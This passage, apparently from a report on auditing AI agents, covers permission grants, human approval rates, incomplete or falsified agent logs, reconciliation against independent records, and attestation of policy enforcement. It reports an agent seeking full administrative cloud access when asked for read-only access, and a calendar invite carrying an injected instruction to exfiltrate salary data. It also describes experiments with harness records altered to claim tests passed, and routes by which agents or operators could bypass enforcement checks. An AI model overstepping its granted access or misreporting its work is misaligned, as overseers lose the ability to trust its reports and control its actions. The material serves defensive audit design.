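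Excess rights are common where people set permissions for convenience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any other command. Agents can also seek more access than they need. When a user at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

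Kasselman and colleagues recommend that agents request only the minimum permissions for a task, but their draft does not cover how to work out those permissions, which is the difficult part. When Noyan labelled invented office tasks with the permissions they needed, 46 labels initially exceeded the limits set for the roles. Revising the policy and the tasks together reduced the number to three.

Automatic checks for excess rights are still weak. Zhao describes results from CatchBench, a benchmark he helped build with 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. Five rules based on OWASP guidance scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while flagging every configuration as excessive scored 0.601. The rules did clearly better than flagging everything on some sources and slightly worse on two.

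### A click and a grant

Human approval is meant to catch what the rules miss, and vendors often offer a log of approvals as evidence that it does. What the log can show depends on who recorded each approval and exactly what the person approved.

In Zhao's teaching case, the agent emailed a press address on 6 March (tx-23) after a confirmation in its chat window. The earlier email to the outside counsel (tx-19) relied on a grant from the authorization server.

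| | Confirmation for tx-23 | Grant for tx-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Who recorded it | The agent's own interface | The authorization server |
| What the approval record names | An account and a time | An account, a time, the recipient and the attachment's hash |
| What it supports | The interface logged a confirmation under Alvarez's account | Someone signed in as Alvarez approved this file for this recipient before it was sent |

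The agent's log entry for tx-23 gives a recipient and a hash, but nothing links the confirmation in that entry to either. The chat window may have shown Alvarez a different address or an earlier version of the file. The agent's software also wrote the only record of the click, which is a weakness if a client doubts the firm's account.

Kasselman and colleagues write that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Their draft requires the software to tie each confirmation to a grant that others can verify, and does not let the agent treat a local click as sufficient. For example, the authorization server could send a request to an app on the user's phone, where the user approves or refuses it outside the agent's interface. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for this does not fit well when an agent needs confirmation in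 the middle of a task, and that more design work may be needed.

The firm's policy in Zhao's case, not the draft, requires a grant to name the recipient and the attachment. Without that requirement, a valid grant might cover any email the agent sends that afternoon. If the grant names the attachment by its hash, software can identify the file but a lawyer can't, so the approval screen also has to show the document. Even then, the grant is evidence of what the lawyer approved, but not of whether she read it.

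### How often people say yes

The best published figures come from Anthropic and concern programmers using Claude Code. The earlier engineering post reports that users accepted 93 percent of permission requests, and the August 2026 post reports 97 percent. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 previous sessions did so in over 40 percent.

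These figures do not prove that people are careless, because a careful reviewer will also approve nearly all requests if nearly all are harmless. The February study also found that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for new users. Some experienced users may therefore have switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it works.

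An experiment described in the August post tests attention more directly. A research company had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected 6 that auto mode had allowed, and neither caught the remaining 110. The testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

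Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. A lawyer sending a client's file to a real opponent would probably be more careful. Low stakes do not explain the decline during a session as easily, since the testers had little at stake early in the session too. The decline is a good reason for a firm to doubt that its five-hundredth logged approval means as much as its first.

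### One email or forty

Approving each action has advantages. The lawyer sees the finished email just before it goes out and may notice the misfiled page that no rule would catch. Her approval covers only that message, so a mistake affects one email, and she can stop the next one if something looks wrong.

Approving every action separately also uses up the lawyer's attention. Zhao argues that this may encourage automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and that a grant for a limited batch is just as checkable. For example, one grant could list the hashes of forty documents to be sent to the outside counsel. An auditor could still match each email to the grant, and the lawyer could spend ten minutes on a single decision.

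Anthropic's data offer some support for asking users to approve larger decisions. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests that users read plans more closely, though they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. Neither Zhao nor Anthropic tested whether a reviewer would spot one wrong document in a list of forty.

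A batch must also list specific documents by hash, so the documents have to exist before the lawyer approves them. A firm that finds this inconvenient may start approving "all email to the outside counsel this month", which restores the excess rights that the grant was supposed to prevent. The law firm could sensibly approve known documents for known recipients in batches, and require separate approval for new recipients and anything it cannot undo. The separate requests have to stay rare enough for people to read them. Anthropic gives similar advice for auto mode and still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

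According to Zhao, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limitations and remain aware of automation bias. This duty applies from the same dates as the logging duty in Article 12. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations is not evidence of understanding or awareness, and a firm that logs thousands of quick approvals may even be documenting the bias. The firm would learn more from a test like Anthropic's. It could occasionally put a wrong recipient into an approval request, make sure that the email cannot be sent, and count how often its lawyers notice.

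## Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete or false

Suppose the law firm tells a client that a lawyer approved every email its document agent sent outside the firm in March. As proof, the firm hands over the agent's log, which records two emails and an approval for each. The log matches a checkpoint that an outside witness stored on 31 March, so nobody has changed its entries since then. The client still cannot tell whether the agent sent a third email that the harness never logged.

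Designers of tamper-evident logs know about this gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their Agent Flight Recorder, which protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that it receives them all. A signed log gets the top grade on Nian and colleagues' integrity scale no matter how many actions are missing from it. Zhao proves that, under certain assumptions, a log written only by the audited party can never support a claim that every action complied with a policy.

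### Two histories, one log

Zhao's proof assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that did not happen. The proof also assumes that an independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the audited party cannot alter or forge those records.

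An auditor applies a rule to the records, and the rule returns one of three verdicts on the claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. Zhao calls a rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. Here are two ways March at the law firm could have gone.

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | A and B, both approved | A and B, both approved, and C, which nobody approved |
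| Entries in the agent's log | A and B | A and B |
| Did a lawyer approve every email? | Yes | No |

The argument then takes four steps:

1. The rule reads only the agent's log, which is identical in both histories, so it must return the same verdict in both.
2. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history.
3. "Contradicted" would be wrong in the first.
4. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable".

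A more skilled auditor would not do better, because the log contains no trace of the difference. A customer can use the lemma to work out which additional records to ask for.

Soundness is also a stricter standard than most people apply, since a sound rule cannot be wrong in any possible history. Financial auditors, for example, accept some risk of error. If the harness is well tested and the firm has no reason to hide anything, its log makes the claim more likely to be true, even though the lemma shows that the log cannot prove it. After an incident, though, an outside party usually has no good way to estimate how likely an omission is.

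### What support for a claim requires

Zhao derives three corollaries from the lemma, the first of which concerns coverage. If an unapproved email could be added to any history without changing the independent records, no sound rule that relies on those records can return "supported". This is always the case when there are no independent records, but it can also happen when there are some. For example, the mail gateway's log is not enough to support the firm's claim that no client document left without approval if the agent can also upload files to a website.

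The second corollary is that if the policy requires a person to approve each email with its recipient and attachment, the independent records must show an approval of those exact details. Otherwise, the records would be the same if the lawyer had never approved the email and the agent's own interface had logged a confirmation anyway. If the independent records omit the recipient, the lawyer may have approved a different one.

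The third corollary is that an intact log can still be incomplete. In the second history, the harness signs its entries for A and B, and the witness stores a checkpoint for a log of two entries. Every signature and hash is valid, as in the first history. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints therefore cannot make up for the missing independent record.

Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it, because one email without a grant is enough. If the gateway's log shows that the agent sent email C, and the authorization server's complete log for March has no grant that covers it, the claim is false in every history that fits these records. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that would have revealed any violation, however many emails the agent sent. The corollaries give necessary conditions for support, but these may not be sufficient. Zhao mentions a gateway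 that no action can bypass as an example of what an auditor might also need.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The least realistic assumption is that the audited party never invents entries. A harness that is faulty or set up to deceive can log an email it never sent. The three corollaries still hold without this assumption, because allowing invented entries only adds possible histories, and a rule that is unsound for some histories stays unsound when more are added.

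Invented entries are a greater risk when a log is used to contradict a claim. If an unapproved email appears only in the agent's log, it may never have been sent. Firms rarely fabricate evidence against themselves, so an entry that harms the firm's case generally deserves more trust than one that helps it, though a software error could still produce a false one.

Errors by the second writer can hide violations or suggest false ones. If the gateway stops logging during an outage, an unapproved email may go unnoticed. If the authorization server loses a grant, an approved email will look unapproved. An auditor therefore needs to establish that the grant log is complete before treating a missing grant as a violation. Zhao also assumes that an approval recorded under a signed-in account came from the account's holder. If the agent can control the lawyer's browser while she is signed in, it may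 be able to approve its own email.

Whether a record is independent depends on who is relying on it. The law firm's managers can rely on the IT department's gateway, but a client suing the firm cannot, because the managers could tell both teams to delete an entry. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for investigating harm caused by groups of agents, and acknowledges that the design cannot defeat a dishonest record-keeper inside a single organisation. It can only make the deception inconsistent with records that somebody else holds. For the client, the outside counsel's mail server would hold such a record.

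*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) gives this role to every service an agent uses. The receiving service signs a receipt for each call with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The operator cannot forge a receipt without a service's key. At least one of the services the agent calls must be honest, and the scheme works only if services issue receipts, which Figuera admits they currently have no reason to do. If there are no receipts, the agent may have done nothing, or it may have used services that don't issue them.

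### What real harnesses leave out

Zhao's proof shows that an intact log could be incomplete, but not whether this happens in practice. The best evidence on that comes from Dai and colleagues' study of open-source harnesses, mostly for programming agents.

A model, Claude Sonnet 5, first read the source code of sixteen frameworks at fixed versions. It scored each property three times and had to quote a file and line for every score. None of the frameworks kept a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, although three had a partial version. Fourteen either kept no durable session record or rewrote or deleted theirs during normal operation. The other two only added to theirs. None of the sixteen had a second writer.

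A model from another vendor also found no framework with a tamper-evident record. Two people rescored 33 other items from the audit and agreed with the model on 26, or 78.8 percent, just below the 80 percent that Dai and colleagues had set in advance. None of those 33 items were scores for tamper-evident records, so the finding rests mainly on models reading code, though anyone can check the public versions. It also doesn't cover commercial products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

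Dai and colleagues then modified the harness of aider, a programming agent, to falsify its own record in 28 runs. In fourteen, the harness omitted the model's first reply. In the other fourteen, it added a paragraph that the model never wrote, stating that the agent had rerun all the tests and that all had passed. A hash chain over the harness's record verified in all 28 runs, because the record was already incomplete or false when the software hashed it.

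Records can also be incomplete without any interference. In 28 runs of the SWE-agent harness, GPT-5.5 requested 412 tool calls. The saved records lacked 37 of them, or 9 percent, and 19 runs were affected. SWE-agent rejected 21 of the missing calls because they came from replies that requested several calls at once, and 14 because they contained an argument it does not accept. It reported both kinds of rejection to the model but did not save the rejected calls. The other two missing calls are unexplained.

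Most of the missing entries were therefore refused attempts, not secret actions. They still matter to an auditor who wants to know what the agent tried to do. The problem also varied by model. By a slightly narrower count, 15 of the 28 records with GPT-5.5 had gaps or mislabelled entries that could mislead a reader, compared with 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 4 of 28 with Claude Sonnet 5. An operator that switches models may make its log less complete without changing the logging code.

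### Reading the log more closely

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor without a second record could detect tampering from the log itself. They used a script to make 115 altered copies of agent records, each with one entry deleted, rewritten or invented. They improved the script over five rounds, until Claude Sonnet 5 could identify the altered copy only 57.5 percent of the time when it had both versions side by side. Models and volunteers then judged altered and clean copies without seeing the other version.

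| Reader | Altered copies noticed | Clean copies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 41.7% |
| People (majority of three) | 36.5% | 9.6% |

Gemini detected the most alterations but also flagged two in five clean records, so its warnings would be of little use. Claude raised the fewest false alarms but missed about half of the alterations. It detected 66 percent of invented entries but only 39 percent of deletions, probably because a deletion leaves nothing suspicious to read. A stored checkpoint would have exposed all these edits, but not the omissions in the aider test.

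A reader can also find a log convincing when it proves little. When the three models read the original records of 140 runs, they correctly named the software fault the agent had worked on in 74 to 91 percent of the runs, but only 16 to 22 percent of the passages they cited came from material the harness had not written. All of that material was in two files the researchers had added, which contained the output of the failing test and the final code changes. Gemini described 96 percent of its citations as resting on more than the agent's own words, but only 41 percent did according to a mechanical check of who wrote each passage.

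### Reconciliation, step by step

A more reliable method is reconciliation, which compares two independently written records in both directions. Zhao notes that financial auditors do something similar when they start from a third party's confirmation and look for the transaction in a company's books. For the law firm's March emails, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Define the scope, for example every external email with an attachment that left the agent's account between 1 and 31 March.
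2. Obtain the gateway's log directly from the IT department, so that it does not pass through the agent team's hands.
3. Match entries by their correlation identifiers, then compare the recipients and attachment hashes.
4. Look up each gateway entry in the agent's log. An entry without a match suggests an omission.
5. Look up each entry from the agent's log in the gateway's log. An entry without a match suggests an invention or an email that never left.
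6. Set aside the differences that a rule written in advance explains, such as messages that the mail server rejected, and investigate the rest.

In this invented example, the two logs disagree about three of four emails.

| Email | Agent's log | Gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| tx-41 | Outside counsel, file 9f2c | Outside counsel, file 9f2c | The entries match |
| tx-42 | Outside counsel, file 71aa | Newspaper, file 71aa | One log has the wrong recipient |
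| tx-43 | Outside counsel, file c05e | No entry | Invented, or never sent |
| tx-44 | No entry | Newspaper, file 71aa | Missing from the agent's log |

Each log contains three emails, so an auditor who compared only the totals would find nothing wrong. An auditor who only looked up the agent's entries in the gateway's log would miss tx-44. Comparing the two logs can't show who sent tx-44 if the agent shares its account with a lawyer, so the firm should give the agent its own account. To find out whether a lawyer approved each email, the auditor would also have to compare the gateway's log with the authorization server's grants.

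### How well a second writer worked

Dai and colleagues built a second logging system for programming agents. A harness has to call a model and act on a computer, so they recorded both activities. A program between the harness and the model logged all traffic in both directions, and the test sandbox logged every process started and every file changed. Both sets of records went into a separate, hash-chained ledger.

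Software then compared this ledger with the harness's record. One check flagged messages in the ledger that were missing from the record, and a reverse check flagged messages in the record that had never passed between harness and model. Each record format needed its own rule for splitting the file into messages, and most needed exemptions for text that the harness legitimately adds. Together the checks caught all 28 omissions and inventions in the aider test.

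A stricter test covered 84 runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues fixed the rules and exemptions before the first run, then altered copies of 66 records. The checks detected 64 of the alterations. The reverse check flagged none of the 84 unaltered records, and the other check flagged 15, all SWE-agent records that did lack tool calls. The reverse check flagged every clean record when Dai and colleagues compared it with the ledger of a different task, so the rules were not too lenient to raise an alarm. In a later test of two more harnesses under the same rules, the checks detected 52 of 56 alterations and raised no false alarms.

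In an earlier test, the reverse check flagged 37 of 115 clean records when it used only the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named beforehand. After they looked at the records and added more exemptions, it flagged one. A company setting up reconciliation for its own agents should probably expect many false alarms at first, and each exemption it adds creates another place where a harness's misreporting could go undetected.

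Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to add one false passage to each of 100 records without being caught. The reverse check caught all 65 passages that contained new text. It missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same run, because it checked only whether the sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. A revised check normally lets each ledger entry account for only one passage, and it caught all 50 attempts in the second round. The law firm's auditor should also match entries one to one, because otherwise a log that lists one real email twice will pass.

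The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, although the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much. Logging the model traffic added only about a millisecond per call.

All these results come from a sandbox in which the agents worked on fourteen programming tasks for at most seven minutes each. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could reach the network only through the logging program. Many companies give their agents open internet access, and some agents run for days across several machines, so the same checks would probably miss more there. No company has published a comparable test on agents in ordinary use.

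The study's findings also depend on trusting the operator, who ran both writers. For model traffic, the provider's copies can reduce the need for that trust. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and each matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they tested later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls.

### When both writers share a blind spot

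Reconciliation detects only differences between logs. Suppose the document agent runs a script that uploads a client's file to a file-sharing site. The harness logs only the command that started the script, and the mail gateway doesn't record the upload, so the two email logs match. Zhao's first corollary applies because the upload doesn't change the independent record.

A second writer is therefore most useful if it misses different things from the first. *AgentSight* (2025), a paper on a monitoring system for agents, contrasts two common kinds of log. Logs from inside the agent's software contain its prompts and tool calls but miss what happens in other programs on the machine. Operating system logs cover those programs but lack the context needed to distinguish a harmless action from a malicious one. The law firm could detect the upload by adding network logs.

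Two logs can also match because their writers received the same false information. Dai and colleagues modified another harness so that it reported a failed test as passed, both in its own record and to the model. This happened in 11 of 14 runs. The ledger of model traffic then contained the same false result as the harness's record, so comparing the two did not expose it. The sandbox had separately logged the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes to indicate whether it failed. Checking this code exposed the false result in all 11 runs and raised no alarm in 14 runs with the unmodified harness.

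In two of the runs, the software was still broken at the end. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged from the harness's record alone that the agent had not fixed it, but judged both runs wrongly after also receiving the ledger. Two cases are too few to measure anything, but they suggest that a second record can mislead a reader if it repeats the first one's error.

Sardianos and colleagues propose numbering the entries for each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents, so that a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. They acknowledge that this works only for channels that somebody monitors. Before the agent starts work, their design therefore requires the operator to publish a signed list of the channels it records and those it knows it does not. Nobody has tested the full design, but an operator could adopt the list alone with little effort. If the law firm's list left out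 uploads by scripts, a client could ask about them before sending the firm any documents.

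## What it takes to show that a policy was enforced

In Zhao's teaching case, email policy P-7 requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends a file outside the law firm. Suppose the firm's logs agree on every email the agent sent in March, and a lawyer approved each one. These records support the claim that the agent complied with P-7. They don't show that the firm enforced it, because enforcement also means that something would have stopped forbidden emails the agent never tried to send. The vendor might point to a log line that reads "policy P-7: denied" as proof of this.

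### Five statements in one log line

The vendor is using this line to prove five statements. Each of them could be false even though the line is in the log.

| Statement | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The policy existed | The harness prints "P-7" after every refusal, but nobody ever wrote the rules |
| This version was in force | The firm shows its client version 3, but the decision point was still using version 2 |
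| The decision point evaluated this call against the policy | The mail tool timed out, and the harness logs every failure as a denial |
| The decision determined what happened | The policy software was in a trial mode, which logs verdicts but lets every call through |
| The agent had no other route to the target | The agent then ran a script that connected directly to the mail server |

At most, the log line is evidence that the decision point evaluated the call. The label "P-7" does not identify the text or version of the policy. The word "denied" records the decision but does not show whether the call was blocked. The line also covers only the route on which the harness logged the call.

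A log without any violations proves even less. Suppose the enforcement point worked throughout March in one scenario and ran in trial mode all month in another. If the model requested only approved emails, the logs and deliveries are identical in both, so by Zhao's argument about identical records, no sound rule can tell the scenarios apart. A more complete log would not help, because they differ only in what would have happened if the model had requested a forbidden email. The firm needs evidence about how it built the system, or it has to try to send a forbidden email on purpose.

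### The policy text and the version in force

The firm can prove that a policy existed by a certain date without publishing it. It computes a hash of the full text and gives the hash to a witness, such as the one that stores its log checkpoints. If the firm later shows the text to a client, she can hash it and compare the result with the stored hash. A hash stored on 1 March makes any later change to the text of version 3 detectable, but it does not show that any software was using version 3.

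To show that a policy was enforced, the decision point has to record the hash of the policy it loaded with every decision. It also needs to record the hash of any list the policy refers to. For example, if the policy allows email to "approved domains" and an administrator adds a newspaper's domain to that list, the policy's text and hash stay the same even though the agent can now email the newspaper.

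Zhao sets a similar test for the claim that a deployed agent is the one its operator documented. The record of a run must identify the versions of the model, the tool descriptions and controls such as approval gates, and those versions must match the ones in force. According to Zhao, draft documentation guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, covers models and datasets but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no field for an approval gate or a permission policy.

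### Signed decision records

A signed decision record contains the decision point's decision and the basis for it, signed with the decision point's own key. It holds the same details as an ordinary decision record, but identifies the policy by its hash. For the email to the newspaper, an auditor with the policy text and the recorded details can run the policy again and check that the result is "deny". This works because the policy is a fixed set of rules, whereas a language model acting as judge might give a different answer the second time.

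Surapani and colleagues trace a hypothetical refusal from the user's request to the final record. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise her week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send her salary information to an outside address. The enforcement point refuses the assistant's request to the HR system and then its outgoing email. The user had delegated only the right to read her calendar, and both requests resulted from untrusted text. The record lists the rule that applied and the sources that influenced the request. The user can then confirm the refusal, allow the action once or narrow the assistant's permissions. If the record contained only the word "denied", she would have little basis for choosing.

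The harness must not be able to use the decision point's key, or it could sign a denial that the decision point never issued. The signed record also proves nothing about details the decision point did not examine. Every call in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a cloud platform for running agents, goes through a permission check, but Surapani and colleagues found that the check covers actions and resources and not argument values. A signed "allow" from such a check would not show that anything had checked an argument such as the recipient.

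The main proposal for agent permissions, drafted by Kasselman and colleagues, does not yet include signed decision records. *WIMSE Authorization Evidence*, an individual IETF draft from July 2026, points out that the proposal requires an audit log to include the authorization decision but does not define a signed record of it.

### Effects at the target

To show that a denial had an effect, the firm needs records from the system the call was meant to reach. Suppose the decision point allowed 300 emails in March and denied 12, and the mail gateway's complete log shows that it delivered all 300 and none of the 12. Then the verdicts almost certainly determined which emails were delivered. If the policy had been in trial mode, the 12 would have gone out too. If a mail outage had stopped them, it would probably have stopped some of the 300 as well. This comparison, a form of reconciliation, works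 only for a period in which the decision point denied something.

In Zhao's case, the gateway delivered an email to a press address although the authorization server had no grant for it. The gateway recorded a violation of P-7 but did not enforce the policy. Zhao's worksheet recommends that the gateway check for a grant before it delivers a message, which would make it an enforcement point as well as a source of records.

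### Other routes to the target

Whether an agent can get around a check depends on where the check sits. Surapani and colleagues compare four positions, using the calendar assistant's email:

- A check next to the model can block the call, but another agent can bypass it by calling the email tool directly.
- A check built into the email tool receives the recipient's address but not the history of the task. It cannot distinguish this email from one that the user requested.
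- A check at the mail service receives a valid token and an outside address. Without more information, it must either refuse all outside email or allow this one.
- A check in the software that coordinates the agents can use the whole history, but it does not cover calls that go around that software.

Only the check at the mail service can stop a call that bypasses the rest of the system. Surapani and colleagues recommend combining checks at different positions, because no single position has both the history and control over the target.

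The law firm's best evidence that the agent has no other route to the mail server is that only the gateway holds the server's credential. The firm can document this with the server's settings, a list of everyone who has the gateway's credential, and the server's log, which should show that every email from the agent came through the gateway.

This evidence covers only one mail server. Blocking all connections from the agent's machine except those to the gateway would probably be easier for the firm than producing the same evidence for every other service the machine can reach.

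### Test calls that the policy ought to refuse

If the agent never requests anything forbidden, the firm can run a refusal test by sending a call that the policy should refuse and checking at the target that it had no effect. The tester should insert the call where the harness receives the model's output. If the tester instead asks the model to do something forbidden, such as emailing a newspaper, the model may decline, which would leave the policy untested.

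A refusal is also weak evidence that a policy was enforced unless the call would otherwise have worked. Mellafe Zuvic's payout test met this condition, because LangChain ran the same call when ScopeGate was not checking it.

The law firm should keep its policy on during this comparison, but it can send two emails that carry the same harmless, approved file and differ only in the recipient. One goes to the outside counsel, and the other goes to a mailbox that the tester controls at an unlisted domain. Only the first should arrive. The firm can then change one condition at a time, for example by using an expired approval or a different attachment. It can also test whether another route is open by trying to connect to the mail server directly from the agent's machine.

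Unusual inputs, such as look-alike letters from other alphabets or values of the wrong type, can expose errors that an obvious test would miss. Mellafe Zuvic found the "NaN" error in ScopeGate this way.

A passed test shows that certain calls, sent by a certain route at a certain time, did not reach the target. Mellafe Zuvic similarly limits the result of the test in which a language model kept revising its attacks to that attacker and that number of attempts. If the firm runs one test at a random time each day, it will notice when the policy is off for a whole day, but it has only a 1 in 24 chance of detecting a one-hour gap. A dishonest operator could also enforce the policy only for calls it recognises as tests, so test emails should look like ordinary ones.

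A failed test is more conclusive than a passed one. If a forbidden email arrives in the tester's mailbox, the firm did not enforce the policy for that call, whatever its log shows.

### Remote attestation, step by step

A client usually cannot inspect the firm's machines. The firm could publish the code of a strict enforcement point and run a different program. Remote attestation lets her check from a distance which software a machine has loaded. It depends on a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer. The check works as follows:

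1. The firm publishes the code of its enforcement point. The client, or an expert she trusts, builds the program from this code and computes the hash that the hardware ought to report.
2. When the firm's machine loads the program, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
3. The client sends a new random number, called a nonce. This challenge prevents the firm from answering with an old report.
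4. The hardware puts the measurement and the nonce into a report and signs it with a protected key. The signed report is often called a quote.
5. The client checks that the signature traces back to the hardware maker or cloud provider, that the nonce is hers, and that the measurement matches the hash she expected.

If the firm changes a single line of the program, the measurement changes and the comparison fails.

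A quote can also cover the program's output. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use this to show that an agent's reply passed through a particular guardrail, a program that screens replies or actions. The operator publishes the guardrail but can keep the agent secret. For each reply, the hardware signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's message and the agent's reply.

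Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's servers. Verification correctly failed in all 10 trials with altered guardrail code, all 100 with an altered quote and all 100 with an altered reply. Generating replies and running the guardrails took 25 to 38 percent longer than on an ordinary server, and each quote took another tenth of a second. The protected machine cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with 1 cent for an ordinary one that could run the agent.

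These quotes prove that the guardrail ran, but the guardrail made many errors. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues used, missed 46 percent of the unsafe content in their test. A dishonest operator can also study the published guardrail and look for harmful replies that it lets through. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their method as proof of safety.

### Omega: attesting the policy along with the agent

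*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) extends attestation to a whole system for running agents. The system, Omega, is meant for customers who do not want to rely on the cloud company that hosts their agents.

Omega runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hardware protects from the cloud company that rents it out. The language model runs on a graphics processor with similar protection. The software has three levels of privilege. A small monitor with the highest privilege measures the other software as it starts. An orchestrator at the next level starts the agents and enforces the policy. The agents have the lowest privilege and no direct network access, so all their tool calls and messages to other agents must pass through the orchestrator.

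A policy can limit which tools an agent calls, what argument values it passes and how often it calls them, or it can require the user's consent. The orchestrator checks each call against the policy, forwards or refuses it, and records the decision in a tamper-evident log.

The customer first sends a nonce and verifies the platform, then sends her own policy and another nonce with each task. Omega returns the result with the relevant part of the log and a report that covers the model, the agent's code, the policies, her input and the result. The report ties the result to a particular version of the policy, unlike the log line "policy P-7: denied". To save time, Omega measures only new components and reuses earlier measurements of the others.

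Bodea and colleagues also checked the attestation protocol with Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols mathematically. They proved that if the customer's verification succeeds, a genuine copy of Omega computed the result with the components she requested. The proof assumes that the hardware's reports are reliable.

They measured the following costs on a server with AMD processors and an Nvidia H100 graphics processor:

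| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Time per agent step, compared with ordinary containers (lightweight isolated environments) | 36% longer on average |
| Time per agent step, compared with ordinary virtual machines | 7% longer on average |
| Time per agent step, compared with a separate confidential machine for each agent | 5–20% shorter |
| Checking one tool call against the policy | 39.8 milliseconds |
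| Attesting the platform, the model and the agent | 8.3, 15.6 and 1.6 seconds |
| Attesting one input and its result | About 0.2 seconds |

The per-step time comparisons exclude the time Omega takes to measure its components. Omega can reuse many of its attestation reports, so a customer would not have to wait 25 seconds for every task. The policy check adds less than 2.5 percent to the time of a model request.

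These results come from a prototype that lacked the separation into privilege levels and the measured start-up. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a separate test that the separation would add at most 0.03 percent to the running time. The low overhead is plausible, and the design is probably fast enough to use. But the prototype lacked the hardware barrier that is supposed to keep an agent from altering the policy engine, so the measurements do not show whether a finished system would be as secure as intended.

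Bodea and colleagues also used simulated tools to test five kinds of attack, each with 20 prompts and in ten runs. Between 90 and 100 percent of the attacks succeeded without a policy, and none succeeded with one. However, the team had written the policies specifically for these attacks. In one kind of attack, a hidden instruction increases the amount of a payment. The policy for it only asks the user to confirm the transfer, so the protection depends on the user reading the request.

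The agent sometimes failed at the user's task even when a policy blocked the attack. With the best of three models, it made the correct tool call 99 percent of the time in normal use, 71 percent under attack, and 81 percent under attack with a policy.

### What a valid quote leaves open

Attestation replaces trust in the firm with trust in whoever makes the hardware and protects its signing keys. Jin and colleagues rely on Amazon, for example, to measure the code correctly. This is reasonable if a client suspects the law firm, since Amazon has little to gain from helping the firm in a dispute, but less reasonable if the client's dispute is with Amazon.

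Omega does not protect against physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Researchers have broken hardware of this kind in both ways, for instance by connecting equipment between a processor and its memory. An attacker who extracts a signing key can produce a valid quote for software that the machine never loaded. A firm under suspicion has physical access to a server in its own office, so a quote from a machine in an independent data centre is better evidence.

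Attestation shows what software a machine loaded, but an attacker may exploit a flaw in that software afterwards. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, therefore goes too far when it describes attestation as proof that an agent is running unmodified code in an uncompromised environment. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component continues to behave as measured and do not defend against a later compromise. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run commands inside the protected area might bypass the guardrail. They suggest limiting the secret part of the agent to text that the machine cannot execute.

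Correct code can also enforce a policy that contains a mistake. Suppose the firm wants to limit the agent to one call to `send_email` per task, but misspells the tool's name in the rule that counts the calls. The policy engine would count calls to a tool that does not exist and never reach the limit. The agent could then send forty emails in one task, even though the measurement matched the published code and the hash matched the approved policy.

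Finally, a quote covers only the software on the attested machine. It does not show what a mail server or an outside tool does with a call it receives. The firm could also run a second, unattested copy of the agent and show the client quotes only from the first. For email, the firm can rule this out by keeping the mail server's credential inside the attested machine, so that no other copy can send messages through that server.

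### Whether zero-knowledge proofs are practical here

A zero-knowledge proof would not rely on special hardware. It is a mathematical proof that a computation gave a certain result, and it does not reveal the private inputs. The firm could use one to prove that P-7 returned "deny" for a call without disclosing the recipient.

Jin and colleagues call such proofs "prohibitive" for checking the properties of AI models, but they did not measure how much computation the proofs require. Comparing a domain, a hash and a time takes far less computation than running a language model, so a proof about the policy check alone may be practical. It would still cover only the verdict, not the effect of the call or other routes to the target. If the law firm can show its decision records to an auditor in confidence, the auditor can rerun the policy instead of relying on a proof.

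## How logs are reviewed, and what they settled in the 2026 incidents

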